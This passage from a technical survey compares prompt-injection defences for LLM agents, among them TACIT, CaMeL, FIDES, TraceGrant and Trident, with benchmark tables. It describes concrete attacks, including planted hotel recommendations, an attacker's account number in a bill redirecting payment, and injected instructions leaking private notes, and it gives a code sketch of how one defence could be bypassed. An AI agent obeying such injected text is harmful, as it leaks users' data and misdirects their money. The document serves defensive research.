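Nothing leaked with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted every injection, and MiniMax M2.5 resisted all but three. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the malicious requests, which involved no injection. The test is therefore better evidence about agents that obey a malicious user than about prompt injection.

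In most injection trials, the model would probably have kept the secret even without the type system, which the paper credits with blocking every attack. The paper gives examples of attempted leaks that the compiler rejected but doesn't report how often this happened. The ten injections were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to TACIT might have found a mistake in the implementation that they didn't expose.

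I would put more weight on the type rule than on the score.

 The rule covers any program that a model might write, while 131 trials can only reveal mistakes in how the researchers implemented it.

The wrapper didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 119 of 120 with it and 100 without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 108 with it and 106 without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper partly reflects their experimental setup. The model often ran out of time or turns, and when it noticed an injection it sometimes stopped to warn the user.

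### TACIT on AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo's four standard domains to TACIT, keeping the original tasks and attacks. They ran two models already tested in the CaMeL paper and copied CaMeL's figures from that paper.

| Model | Domain | Successful attacks, TACIT | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, TACIT | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 0 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 56.9% | 52.8% |
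| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Workspace | 0 of 574 | 0 of 574 | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slack | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 | 40.0% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel | 0 of 140 | 0 of 140 | 64.3% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini-high | Workspace | 0 of 574 | 0 of 574 | 52.9% | 81.4% |
| o4-mini-high | Slack | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini-high | Travel | 1 of 140 | 0 of 140 | 68.6% | 74.3% |

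The one successful attack on TACIT planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. Odersky and colleagues blame AgentDojo's scoring, which checked only for the other hotel's name. The agent did nothing its policy forbids, but the attacker's text reached the user, which is a mild case of altered content.

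The paper describes TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, where the two systems are within about four percentage points of each other. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT trails by 28.5 points in the workspace domain and 21 points in Slack. CaMeL has the higher rate in six of the eight rows.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed only two of 140 travel trials (1.4%), which distorts any average that includes travel. TACIT leads CaMeL by about 53% to 39% over all four domains, but CaMeL leads by about 52% to 49% without travel. The paper doesn't explain the low travel figure, which probably reflects a problem with that model or run, since CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel trials with o4-mini-high. In separate tests, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 25% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

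### What blocked the AgentDojo attacks?

Odersky and colleagues didn't run the two models on AgentDojo without TACIT, so their results don't show how many attacks the models would have resisted anyway. *AutoDojo* provides a rough baseline. With no defence, one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 23.6% of banking cases, 86.7% of Slack cases and 50.7% of travel cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model from the same family, but it probably wouldn't have resisted every attack without TACIT.

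The tool interface probably accounts for much of the protection against injections. In the adapted domains, most operations that read untrusted text, such as emails, calendar entries, Slack messages, web pages and hotel reviews, return it wrapped. The model that writes the agent's programs therefore never receives most of the injections. A program can pass the wrapped text to a quarantined model, which may follow an injection but has no tools.

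The types contribute by keeping the text wrapped, but they seem to do less to restrict actions. In TACIT's main library, every operation that touches files or the network requires a capability. The published AgentDojo interface lists no such requirement for operations like `sendMoney` or `sendEmail`. The instructions to the model also warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and advise it to place them with care. If the compiler does allow these operations inside `map`, it would accept a program like this:

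```
readFile("bill.txt").map { bill =>
  val account = prompt("Find the account to pay:\n" + bill)
  sendMoney(account, 98.70, "Bill", "2026-12-01")
}
```

Here `prompt` calls the quarantined model. An injection in the bill could make that model return the attacker's account number, and the program would send the money there. Most of AgentDojo's standard attacks have goals unrelated to the user's task, so they would rarely use this route. So the near-perfect scores don't show that TACIT protects the arguments of actions the task requires.

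A stricter interface could protect some of them. For the Project X task, a developer could define an operation that requires a mail capability and accepts a wrapped body:

```
def sendMail(to: String, body: Classified[String])
    (using Mail): Unit

val summary = searchEmails("Project X").map { emails =>
  prompt("Summarise these emails:\n" + emails)
}
sendMail(manager, summary)
```

Code inside `map` couldn't call `sendMail`, because the function would capture the mail capability. Code outside `map` can't unwrap an address found in the emails, so it couldn't use one as the recipient. The wrapper would then act like the label U, with `sendMail` accepting an untrusted body but only a trusted recipient. This protection assumes the model hasn't read the unwrapped emails before it writes the program.

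### How TACIT differs from CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies CaMeL as a version of the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a quarantined model reads untrusted data. TACIT also uses two models. CaMeL enforces its rules with an interpreter that tracks data while a plan runs, whereas TACIT uses a compiler that checks the code before it runs and tracks which capabilities each part can use.

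This gives TACIT's agents a richer language than CaMeL's, which is a subset of Python where programs can't define functions. Allowing function definitions would make it much harder to analyse data flows before a program runs, because the analysis would have to work out which function each call might reach. Capture sets avoid this problem because each function's type records what it may use, so the compiler can check functions one at a time.

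Odersky and colleagues see a second advantage in how TACIT handles conversations with several turns. A labeled value loses its label when it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, and they argue that CaMeL is vulnerable to this over several turns. A wrapped value in TACIT never enters the cloud model's conversation, so it keeps its protection.

The advantage applies only to data that someone has wrapped. TACIT runs a single agent loop, so the model reads the output of one program before it writes the next. If that output includes an ordinary web page, an injection on the page can influence every later program, and TACIT keeps no record that the page was untrusted. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, writes its plan without reading the page.

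## Which agent frameworks separate planning from acting, and what do they guarantee?

Agent designs differ in how much a model can still decide after untrusted text arrives. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose one principle for all of them: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard reliably, so each of their patterns limits the tasks an agent can do in exchange for protection.

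### Choosing from fixed actions

In the most restrictive pattern, the developer defines a list of actions and the model only translates the user's request into one of them. No result goes back to the model. For the Project X task, the list might include `forwardProject(project, recipient)`, which finds the relevant emails and forwards them unchanged.

No model reads the emails, so an injection can't cause an unrequested action, change the recipient or distort a summary. The manager still receives the stranger's email as written, so the stranger can still lie to the manager. The user also doesn't get the summary they asked for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this pattern moves most of the work into designing the commands and loses much of a model's flexibility. It suits a customer-service bot that only needs to do things like retrieve a link to the customer's last order.

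### Fixing a list of calls before reading

A looser design lets the model write a plan from the user's request and then holds the agent to it:

```
1. Mail.read("Project X")
2. Mail.send(manager, ____)
```

The model reads the emails after the first call and fills in the blank. The software executes only the listed calls, so an injection can't add one that forwards private mail. The injection also can't change the recipient, because the plan already contains the manager's address. But it can control the text of the message, so the false summary is still possible.

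How well a plan protects arguments depends on how much it leaves blank. If the user asks for a reply to whoever raised the budget, the plan leaves the recipient blank, and an attacker may be able to fill it in. Broad commands cause a similar problem. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' cases, a file assistant commits to using only `find` and `mv`, which find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

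A variant called map-reduce limits how much injected text can alter the content. A separate model reads each email and must answer with one of a few permitted values, such as "on schedule", "delayed" or "no information". Ordinary code then counts the answers and writes the message. The stranger's email can change only one of the five answers, but a stranger who sends ten emails can change ten answers. The manager receives a tally instead of a written summary.

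### Handling results by name

Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model calls the tools, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, connects them. The Project X task would run like this:

1. The privileged model requests the emails. The orchestrator fetches them, stores them, and gives the model only a name, `$emails`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$emails`. The quarantined model writes one, and the orchestrator stores it as `$summary`.
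3. The privileged model proposes `Mail.send(manager, $summary)`.
4. The orchestrator replaces `$summary` with the stored text and sends the message.

The privileged model can choose its calls one at a time because the names don't reveal what the emails contain. An injection can't cause an unrequested action or change a recipient that the privileged model took from the user's request, but it can still control the summary.

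An injection can also control a recipient that comes from the emails. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a quarantined model extracts the sender's address from an email and the plan uses it in the reply. An injection can't change the subject or body, which the plan supplies, but the address remains untrusted, and hiding it behind a name doesn't make it safer to use.

Private data can escape in the same way. In an example from Dongol, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and sends the reply to the attacker. The email contains an instruction to quote the notes, and the quarantined model follows it. Every call is in the plan, so separating the two models doesn't prevent the leak.

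### Writing the whole program first

CaMeL extends the dual-model design by having the privileged model write a complete program in restricted Python. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The quarantined model works like a function that extracts structured information, and the interpreter attaches these records to the model's answers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

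The records would stop the leak of Alice's notes, because a reply based partly on private notes is also private. However, Dongol shows that an attacker who can see refused calls with their arguments may still learn about the notes, while revealing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in this example.

An injection can't add calls to a CaMeL program, though it may influence which existing branch runs. The policy for `Mail.send` determines whether the injection can choose a recipient. A false summary would still pass the policy check, as it would under any rule based on provenance.

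All these designs assume that the user's request is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user may paste text from an attacker's website into the request, where the planner will read it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, make the same objection to CaMeL and suggest screening requests first.

### FIDES and selective hiding

FIDES, the agent design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, has no fixed plan. Its model chooses each call after the last one finishes, as in the basic agent loop, but the software controls what the model may read. On the Project X task, it works as follows:

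1. The context, meaning everything the model has received so far, starts with the system message and the user's request. Both are labeled T.
2. The model proposes `Mail.read`. The software labels the decision and each argument T, then checks the call against the policy.
3. The mailbox returns five emails with labels on their individual fields. The software compares each label with the context's label. Showing the model an email's body would lower the context from T to U, so the software stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A trusted field, such as a date recorded by the mail server, stays visible.
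4. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the stored emails. The answer goes into another variable, `#summary`, labeled U. The context is still T.
5. The model proposes `Mail.send(manager, #summary)`.
6. The software substitutes the summary for the variable's name and attaches its label. The decision and the recipient are T, and the body is U.
7. The software checks the completed call against the policy and sends the message only if it passes.

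The original dual-model pattern keeps all untrusted text from the privileged model. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it would change the context's label, so the model can read trusted results directly. The model can ask to inspect a variable, but the context is then labeled untrusted (U) and the policy restricts later calls.

The quarantined model can be limited to answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form along with the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't put a new instruction in it.

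Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The decision to make a consequential call and all its arguments must be T, apart from any arguments that the developer exempts, such as a message body.
- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data out only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

For the second policy, a label lists the permitted readers, and data derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If each email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, for example, the summary may go to the manager only if the manager sent or received all five emails. To loosen this restriction, a developer could give project emails a wider list of readers or enforce only the trusted-action policy. Costa and colleagues argue that, under that policy alone, any disclosure results from a trusted decision and can be presumed intentional.

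The permitted-flow policy limits what injections can leak, but it doesn't stop injections by itself. If the developer exempts the body from the trusted-action policy, the false summary is the only one of the three harms still possible. Costa and colleagues mention an injection that makes the summary empty.

These guarantees assume that the user's messages, the system message, the tool descriptions and the models are trustworthy. They also assume an attacker who can change data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls. The labels also have to be right. If a developer labels the stranger's email T, the software will show it to the planner and allow whatever the planner does next.

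### TraceGrant and values found at run time

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for cases where the user authorises an action but some of its details become known only during the run. For example, if the user writes "send it to my manager" without giving an address, the agent has to look up the address, perhaps in a company directory.

Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model turns the user's request and a fixed list of tools into a "contract". Its four parts for this task might be:

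| Part | Project X example |
|---|---|
| Permission | Read project emails, search the directory, send one message |
| Obligation | Find the emails and the manager's address before sending |
| Evidence | Take the recipient from the address field of the manager's directory record |
| Completion | Confirm that the mail tool sent this message to this recipient |

Ordinary code checks that the contract is consistent and that every argument that determines an action's target or scope has an approved source. The agent then works in a normal loop and may read anything, including the injection. But a value can serve as evidence only if it comes from the right tool, query and field at the right stage of the task. If several records match, a fixed rule must select one, because the model's choice doesn't count as evidence.

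The software allows a proposed action if the contract permits it and the evidence supports its arguments. If only evidence is missing, it tells the agent what to look for. It asks the user about messages with suspicious content, such as scripts or passwords, and denies everything else. Each approval covers one call with exact arguments, so the agent can't get approval for the manager's address and then substitute the stranger's.

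TraceGrant prevents unrequested actions and lets untrusted data supply a recipient only through a source named in the contract. An email claiming that the manager has a new address wouldn't count as such a source. The content check would catch some crude injections in the summary, but not a false statement that the project is on schedule. TraceGrant also relies on other defences to keep message bodies confidential.

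Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant with other defences on AgentDojo, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The table gives averages over three runs.

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.28% | 73.10% | 9.64% |
| CaMeL | 75.30% | 76.40% | 1.48% |
| FIDES | 56.91% | 53.31% | 0.42% |
| TraceGrant | 80.71% | 77.32% | 0% |

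TraceGrant kept most of the undefended agent's usefulness, but the differences in security among the three defences are small. AgentDojo's scoring may account for some of these differences. It counted three attacks as successful against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and judged that none was a real injection.

TraceGrant also stopped all 400 attacks in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where 85% succeeded against an undefended agent. This result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark attacks an agent by adding malicious tools, and TraceGrant fixed its list of permitted tools before the benchmark added them.

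In a more informative test, Liao and colleagues submitted 82 forbidden actions directly to the enforcement software, including calls with values from the wrong source and repeated calls. TraceGrant rejected all 82. With the run-time checks switched off, it rejected only 11.4%.

The researchers then designed 100 attacks with full knowledge of TraceGrant's defences and each task's contract. Two succeeded:

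- The user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had put their own account number in the bill. The contract named that file as the source of the account number, so the payment passed every check.
- The user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The contract specified sources for the transaction number and the amount but omitted the recipient, an optional argument. The agent changed the recipient to the attacker's account.

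The second attack also exposes a weakness in another of the paper's tests, which compared the generated contracts with reference contracts that two outside annotators had prepared for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. The test found no generated contract that was too permissive, but it apparently didn't check whether the reference contracts covered every optional argument that could redirect a payment.

TraceGrant increased the average time per AgentDojo task from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds.

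### Plans in mainstream frameworks

Developers often use "planning" in a weaker sense, where one model writes a list of steps, a second works through them, and the first revises the list if something goes wrong. This can help organise the work, but it doesn't make the second model follow the list. If the planner reads the emails before revising, the new plan is also untrusted.

Liao and colleagues tested an agent that was given a plan in ordinary language, with no contract to enforce it. In the benchmark, attacks on this agent succeeded in 3.27% of cases, compared with 9.64% for the undefended agent and none for the full system, which enforces the plan.

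LangChain's LangGraph framework supports both workflows, which its documentation describes as following predetermined code paths, and agents, which choose their own steps and tools. A developer could write the Project X task as a workflow that reads the emails, has a model without tools summarise them, and sends the summary to the manager. An injection in the emails couldn't add a step to this workflow. A LangGraph agent given the same task would have the same weakness as the basic agent loop.

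A fixed workflow offers less protection if its steps are agents. Strands Agents' *Lesson 11* describes graphs in which the developer sets the order and dependencies in advance, but every node is a full agent. An injection can't reorder the graph, but it can influence how a node uses its tools.

LangGraph developers can also list tools that need approval. LangChain's approval software intercepts a proposed call to one of these tools, saves the agent's state, and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call, much like the effect handler that asks the user before sending mail. The developer can add a function that examines the call's arguments, which could flag any message to someone other than the manager. But the documentation describes no integrity labels, so the application would need its own way to determine whether an address came from an email.

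The function that examines a tool call runs again when the agent resumes. If it no longer asks for approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if the function checks a list of approved addresses and that list changes before the agent resumes, a message the reviewer rejected could still be sent.

The OpenAI Agents SDK likewise leaves these checks to the application. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that developers can require approval for a tool or attach "guardrails", which validate inputs, outputs and tool calls. But input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither covers every tool call in between. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The guide doesn't describe tracking where arguments came from.

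Tan and colleagues compared these three frameworks and a fourth, AutoGen, with ETAS. They found that all four lack effect types and leave developers to write their own checks on the order of operations.

### Labels in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is an exception, because it can enforce integrity labels itself. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft announced that the framework now included FIDES, which tracks labels automatically and checks each tool call before the call runs. FIDES is still experimental, works only in Python, and is off by default.

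Developers still have to label their data sources and declare what data each tool accepts. In May, the framework trusted results from unlabeled tools. According to the Microsoft documentation, it now treats those results as untrusted by default, which is safer if a developer forgets a label. Forgetting to restrict a tool that takes actions may be more dangerous. In the documentation's main example, an agent reads a malicious bug report and then opens a file of secrets, using a tool with no declared restriction. The framework allows this but stops the agent from posting the secrets publicly, because the posting tool accepts only public data.

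The documented settings are also coarser than the policy in the research paper. A developer can declare that a tool doesn't accept untrusted data, but the setting applies to the whole tool. According to Microsoft's announcement, a file-writing tool with this setting won't run if either the path or the contents came from an untrusted source. The same setting on `Mail.send` would block the stranger's address, but also the legitimate summary.

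Without the setting, the framework still hides the emails from the main model by default, so the model can choose the manager's address without reading them. But if the model opens the hidden text, the integrity check won't stop it from using the stranger's address. A developer could have the framework ask the user whenever a call breaks a rule, or write a separate tool that can send mail only to the manager.

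The table compares the designs, assuming that every outside action goes through the software described.

| Design | Who writes the plan | When it is fixed | Can untrusted data alter actions? | Can it alter arguments? | When checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | Developer writes the actions and a model selects one | Before reading | No | No | During execution |
| Fixed list of calls | Model | Before reading | No | Yes, if the plan leaves them blank | During execution |
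| Dual LLM | Privileged model, one call at a time | Never, but the planner doesn't read untrusted text | No | Yes, if they come from untrusted text | During execution |
| CaMeL | Privileged model, as a program | Before reading | Only by selecting existing branches | Yes, where the policy allows | During execution |
| FIDES, as in the paper | Model, one call at a time | Never | Not consequential ones, unless the policy accepts restricted answers | Yes, where the policy allows | During execution |
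| TraceGrant | Model writes the contract and an agent chooses calls | Contract before reading, calls never | Only within the contract | Yes, through approved sources or in message content | Contract before, calls during |
| LangGraph workflow | Developer | Before the run | Only by selecting existing branches, if models have no tools | Yes, unless the code fixes them | During execution, if the developer adds them |
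| Strands graph | Developer sets the order and agents choose calls | Order before the run, calls never | Yes, within each node | Yes | During execution, if the developer adds them |
| LangGraph or OpenAI agent | Model, one call at a time | Never | Yes | Yes | During execution, if the developer adds them |
| Microsoft Agent Framework with FIDES | Model, one call at a time | Never | Yes, except for tools that refuse untrusted data | Yes, with the same exception | During execution |

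## Which tasks remain possible when untrusted data may not choose actions?

An agent can safely act after reading a stranger's email if nothing in the email affects which actions it takes. Many useful tasks fit this rule because the user's request already determines which actions to take, but some don't, such as carrying out whatever instructions an email contains.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

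Costa and colleagues define the difference formally. Let D be the set of states that the user's data might be in when the agent starts, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is in state d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task is data-independent if at least one fixed sequence of calls completes it whatever the data contain. If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent. A call may refer to an earlier result by name, so the text of a message can vary even though the calls stay the same.

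The table places four requests on this scale and shows which planners can carry out each one if only trusted input may choose actions. Each column adds something to the one before it.

| Request | Planner reads every result | Planner passes results by name | With a quarantined model | With endorsed short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward my last three emails to my manager | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
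| Summarise them and send the summary to my manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| If one of them mentions a deadline, add a reminder to my calendar | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do what my to-do list says | No | No | No | Only for actions on a short list |

The first two requests are data-independent. The basic agent loop fails even on the first, because its model reads the emails before it proposes the message. Passing the emails by name solves that problem, but the second request also needs a quarantined model to write the summary.

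The third request is data-dependent, because the right sequence of calls includes a calendar entry for some mailboxes and not for others. The user asked for the reminder, though, so only whether to create it depends on the mailbox. The fourth request is even harder, because the actions themselves come from the to-do list.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate these last two requests by whether a planner could write the whole program in advance, including its branches. A program can contain the test for a deadline, so they count such a task as safe. Only tasks whose operations must come from untrusted content need a new plan partway through.

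This more permissive rule allows far more tasks. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, which found that ordinary code could handle 81% of the tasks and the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text. None of the tasks needed a new plan, assuming that the websites offered a complete set of documented operations. But their design lets untrusted data select any branch the planner has written, and they treat attacks that exploit this as out of scope.

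### Short answers from a quarantined model

Under the stricter rule, the deadline task needs an exception. The planner has to learn one fact from the emails without reading them:

```
emails = Mail.read(latest = 3)
found  = ask("Does any email mention a deadline?", emails) : Bool
if found then Calendar.add(tomorrow, "Check deadlines")
```

Here `ask` calls the quarantined model, and the software restricts the model's output to "yes" or "no", so an injection can at most make the answer wrong.

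Costa and colleagues order the possible forms of an answer by how much information each can carry:

Bool ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ Text

FIDES records this form along with the integrity label, so the answer in the example has the label (U, Bool). A policy could endorse it for a calendar reminder but not for a payment.

Short answers can be enough for fairly complicated tasks. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a quarantined model return only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. One of their agents negotiates meeting times by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's replies and returns a list of one-hour slots, which the main agent compares with the user's calendar. Another agent shops online. The quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it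 supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is, and the main agent uses the median of each score.

With GPT-4o, the defense made neither agent less useful. The calendar agent arranged 91% of meetings, compared with 90% without the defense, and the shopping agent completed 22.4% of purchases correctly, compared with 21.8%. Without the defense, injections made the calendar agent leak private events in 63% of conversations and turned the shopping agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases; with it, both rates were zero.

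### How much influence can an answer carry?

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. If the planner receives several answers, their capacities add up, and the number of possible combinations is 2 to the power of the total.

| Answers the planner receives | Possible combinations | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three suppliers | 3 | 1.58 |
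| One of 63 one-hour slots in a week | 63 | 5.98 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Free text of any length | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An attacker who controls all the emails could have up to 20 bits of influence over a program that uses twenty yes-or-no answers drawn from them. If the program was written beforehand, those bits can only select among its existing branches. For example, when each answer decides whether the agent adds a particular reminder, the attacker controls which of the twenty reminders appear and nothing else. If the program has four possible outcomes, the attacker can choose only among those four, regardless of the number of answers.

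*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running total of this influence. Its planner never reads untrusted text but can revise its plan after each short answer. Before a task begins, an administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for other feedback. The second budget is necessary because an attacker may also be able to make a query fail or get a call refused, and either outcome gives the planner information. Twenty yes-or-no questions can therefore use 20 bits of the first budget and up to 20 of the second.

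The software charges for an answer according to the number of values it could have had, so an unsurprising "no" costs as much as a surprising "yes". When too little of a budget remains, the software withholds the answer. *Trident* proves, with a formalisation in the proof assistant Lean, that an attacker can select among at most

2^(β + σ)

observable runs, if the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same. An observable run consists of the planner's proposals, the replies and the executed calls, but not the hidden text inside a message. With both budgets at zero, every version of the emails leads to the same run. The guarantee is then a form of noninterference.

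This bound is loose at realistic budgets. In tests on data-dependent tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, depending on the model, and 26 bits allow about 67 million combinations. The budgets in these tests were too high to stop anything, so other parts of the design had to block the attacks. Replaying the GPT-4.1 runs with a 32-bit limit on each budget would have reduced the attack success rate from 4.1% to 3.1% and the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%.

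### Why one bit can still matter

Capacity measures how many choices an attacker has, not how much harm each choice can do. Suppose the user writes, "Pay the caterer's invoice if the emails confirm that the food arrived." The emails supply only one bit, yes or no, but a false "yes" sends the money. The same bit would be almost harmless if it only added a reminder to a calendar.

An attacker who wants a quarantined model to answer "yes" could often get that answer without any injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that asks such a model whether each file contains an invoice, then sends the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can use injected text to make the model count a file as an invoice, but could get the same result by writing a real invoice. Limiting the model to short answers reduces prompt injection to something closer to ordinary lying, which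 people already have to guard against when they rely on a stranger's email.

The rest of the action should therefore be as fixed as possible. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to take care of it. The quarantined model reports which of three approved suppliers sent the invoice. The software then takes the account number from the company's own record of that supplier and allows one payment of at most $5,000. An injection that supplies new bank details fails because the payment rule doesn't accept account numbers from emails. But the amount comes from the email, so an attacker could still raise a $500 bill to $5,000, though the money would go to an approved supplier.

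Garby and colleagues warn that their rule limits what a single endorsement can do but not what a chain of endorsements can do, which an attacker can use to amplify a small influence.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand to measure how many remain possible under a strict policy. Twenty-six are data-independent and need no model to read untrusted text, 51 are data-independent but need a quarantined model, and 20 are data-dependent. Sixteen of the 20 are in the banking and Slack domains, where users ask the agent to do things like pay a bill according to a file.

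The researchers labeled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack uses it. They then combined each user task with every attacker goal in its domain, using an attack designed for an attacker who knows the agent's tools. They used GPT-4o for all the attack tests. With the policy off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent loop. Hiding untrusted results reduced this to 21 in FIDES, which still lets its planner open them. With the policy on, no real injection succeeded against either.

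The next table shows tasks completed without attacks, as a simple average of the four domains. Each figure comes from five runs.

| Model | Agent | Policy off | Policy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic loop | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | Basic loop | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| o1 | FIDES | 77.6% | 60.8% |

The policy roughly halved the share of tasks the basic loop completed. It reduced FIDES's completion rate less. With the policy on, that rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic loop's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. The "policy off" column shows that handling results by name lowered the completion rate by about 24 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model's answers, but by only about 6 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

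A perfect planner under this policy would complete every data-independent task, or about 75% by the same average. FIDES with o1 fell short mainly on office and travel tasks. In banking and Slack, its scores were close to the share of data-independent tasks, although the tasks it completed weren't always the expected ones. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner with GPT-4o changed the password because of a large amount, which was a trusted field, without opening the untrusted descriptions.

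These results are limited in two ways. The tested version of FIDES didn't force the quarantined model's answers into a restricted form, so the experiment didn't measure how many data-dependent tasks an agent could still complete using short answers. The policy for consequential actions also checked only whether the decision to make a call was trusted, and ignored the labels of the call's arguments. A task could therefore count as safely completed even if an untrusted file supplied the account number for a payment.

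### Newer measurements

GPT-4o and o1 are out of date, and later work shows that better models help. Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES under the same policies and compared it with Prudentia, an extension whose planner knows the labels and the rules. Before opening a hidden text, Prudentia's planner must also explain why it needs the text and which calls it plans to make afterwards. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without asking a person for anything.

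| Model | Basic loop with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

GPT-4o performed worse with the extra instructions, but the restrictions barely reduced GPT-5's performance. With GPT-5, the basic loop completed 72.3% of tasks when a person approved every consequential action. Prudentia did as well without any approvals, and came fairly close to the 79% of AgentDojo tasks that are data-independent.

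Plans written in advance also work well on websites. Chow and colleagues built a web agent, Baya, that writes a Python program before it reads any live page. It completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same website operations and 55.1% for one that used only a browser. No attack succeeded against Baya on a separate security benchmark. The result required the researchers to document each website's operations by hand and write the missing ones.

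These benchmarks contain few tasks in which the data determines what the agent should do. *AgentDyn* (2026) was an early attempt to provide such tasks, which force an agent to adapt its plan as it reads. *Trident* introduces another benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. In 22 of them the content settles a condition or a choice, in 18 it determines which actions to take, and in three the user asks the agent to do what the content says.

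The table shows the share of tasks completed under attack. Where approvals were possible, the researchers granted every request.

| System | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 86.8% | 20.2% | 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| FIDES without approvals | 26.8% | 39.1% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
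| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 83.9% | 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Trident with approvals | 64.0% | 82.4% | 54.2% | 64.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack on ReplanInject but also completed few tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL finished 116 of 1,215 runs. In another 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data.

*Trident* reports much lower AgentDojo figures for FIDES than Kolluri and colleagues did. It used the version in Microsoft Agent Framework, whose coarser settings may explain part of the difference. It also deliberately used older models, because newer ones resist the standard attacks. Current models would probably complete more tasks.

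Trident did well where the content settled only a condition or a choice, but the 18 tasks in which the content determined the actions remained difficult. Under attack, it completed between 22.0% and 41.4% of them, depending on the model. The narrow answers seldom caused the failures. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers read, only one needed text the planner wasn't allowed to read. In most of the others, a model chose the wrong record or tool, answered a question incorrectly or stopped too early.

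### When the task is to follow instructions in the data

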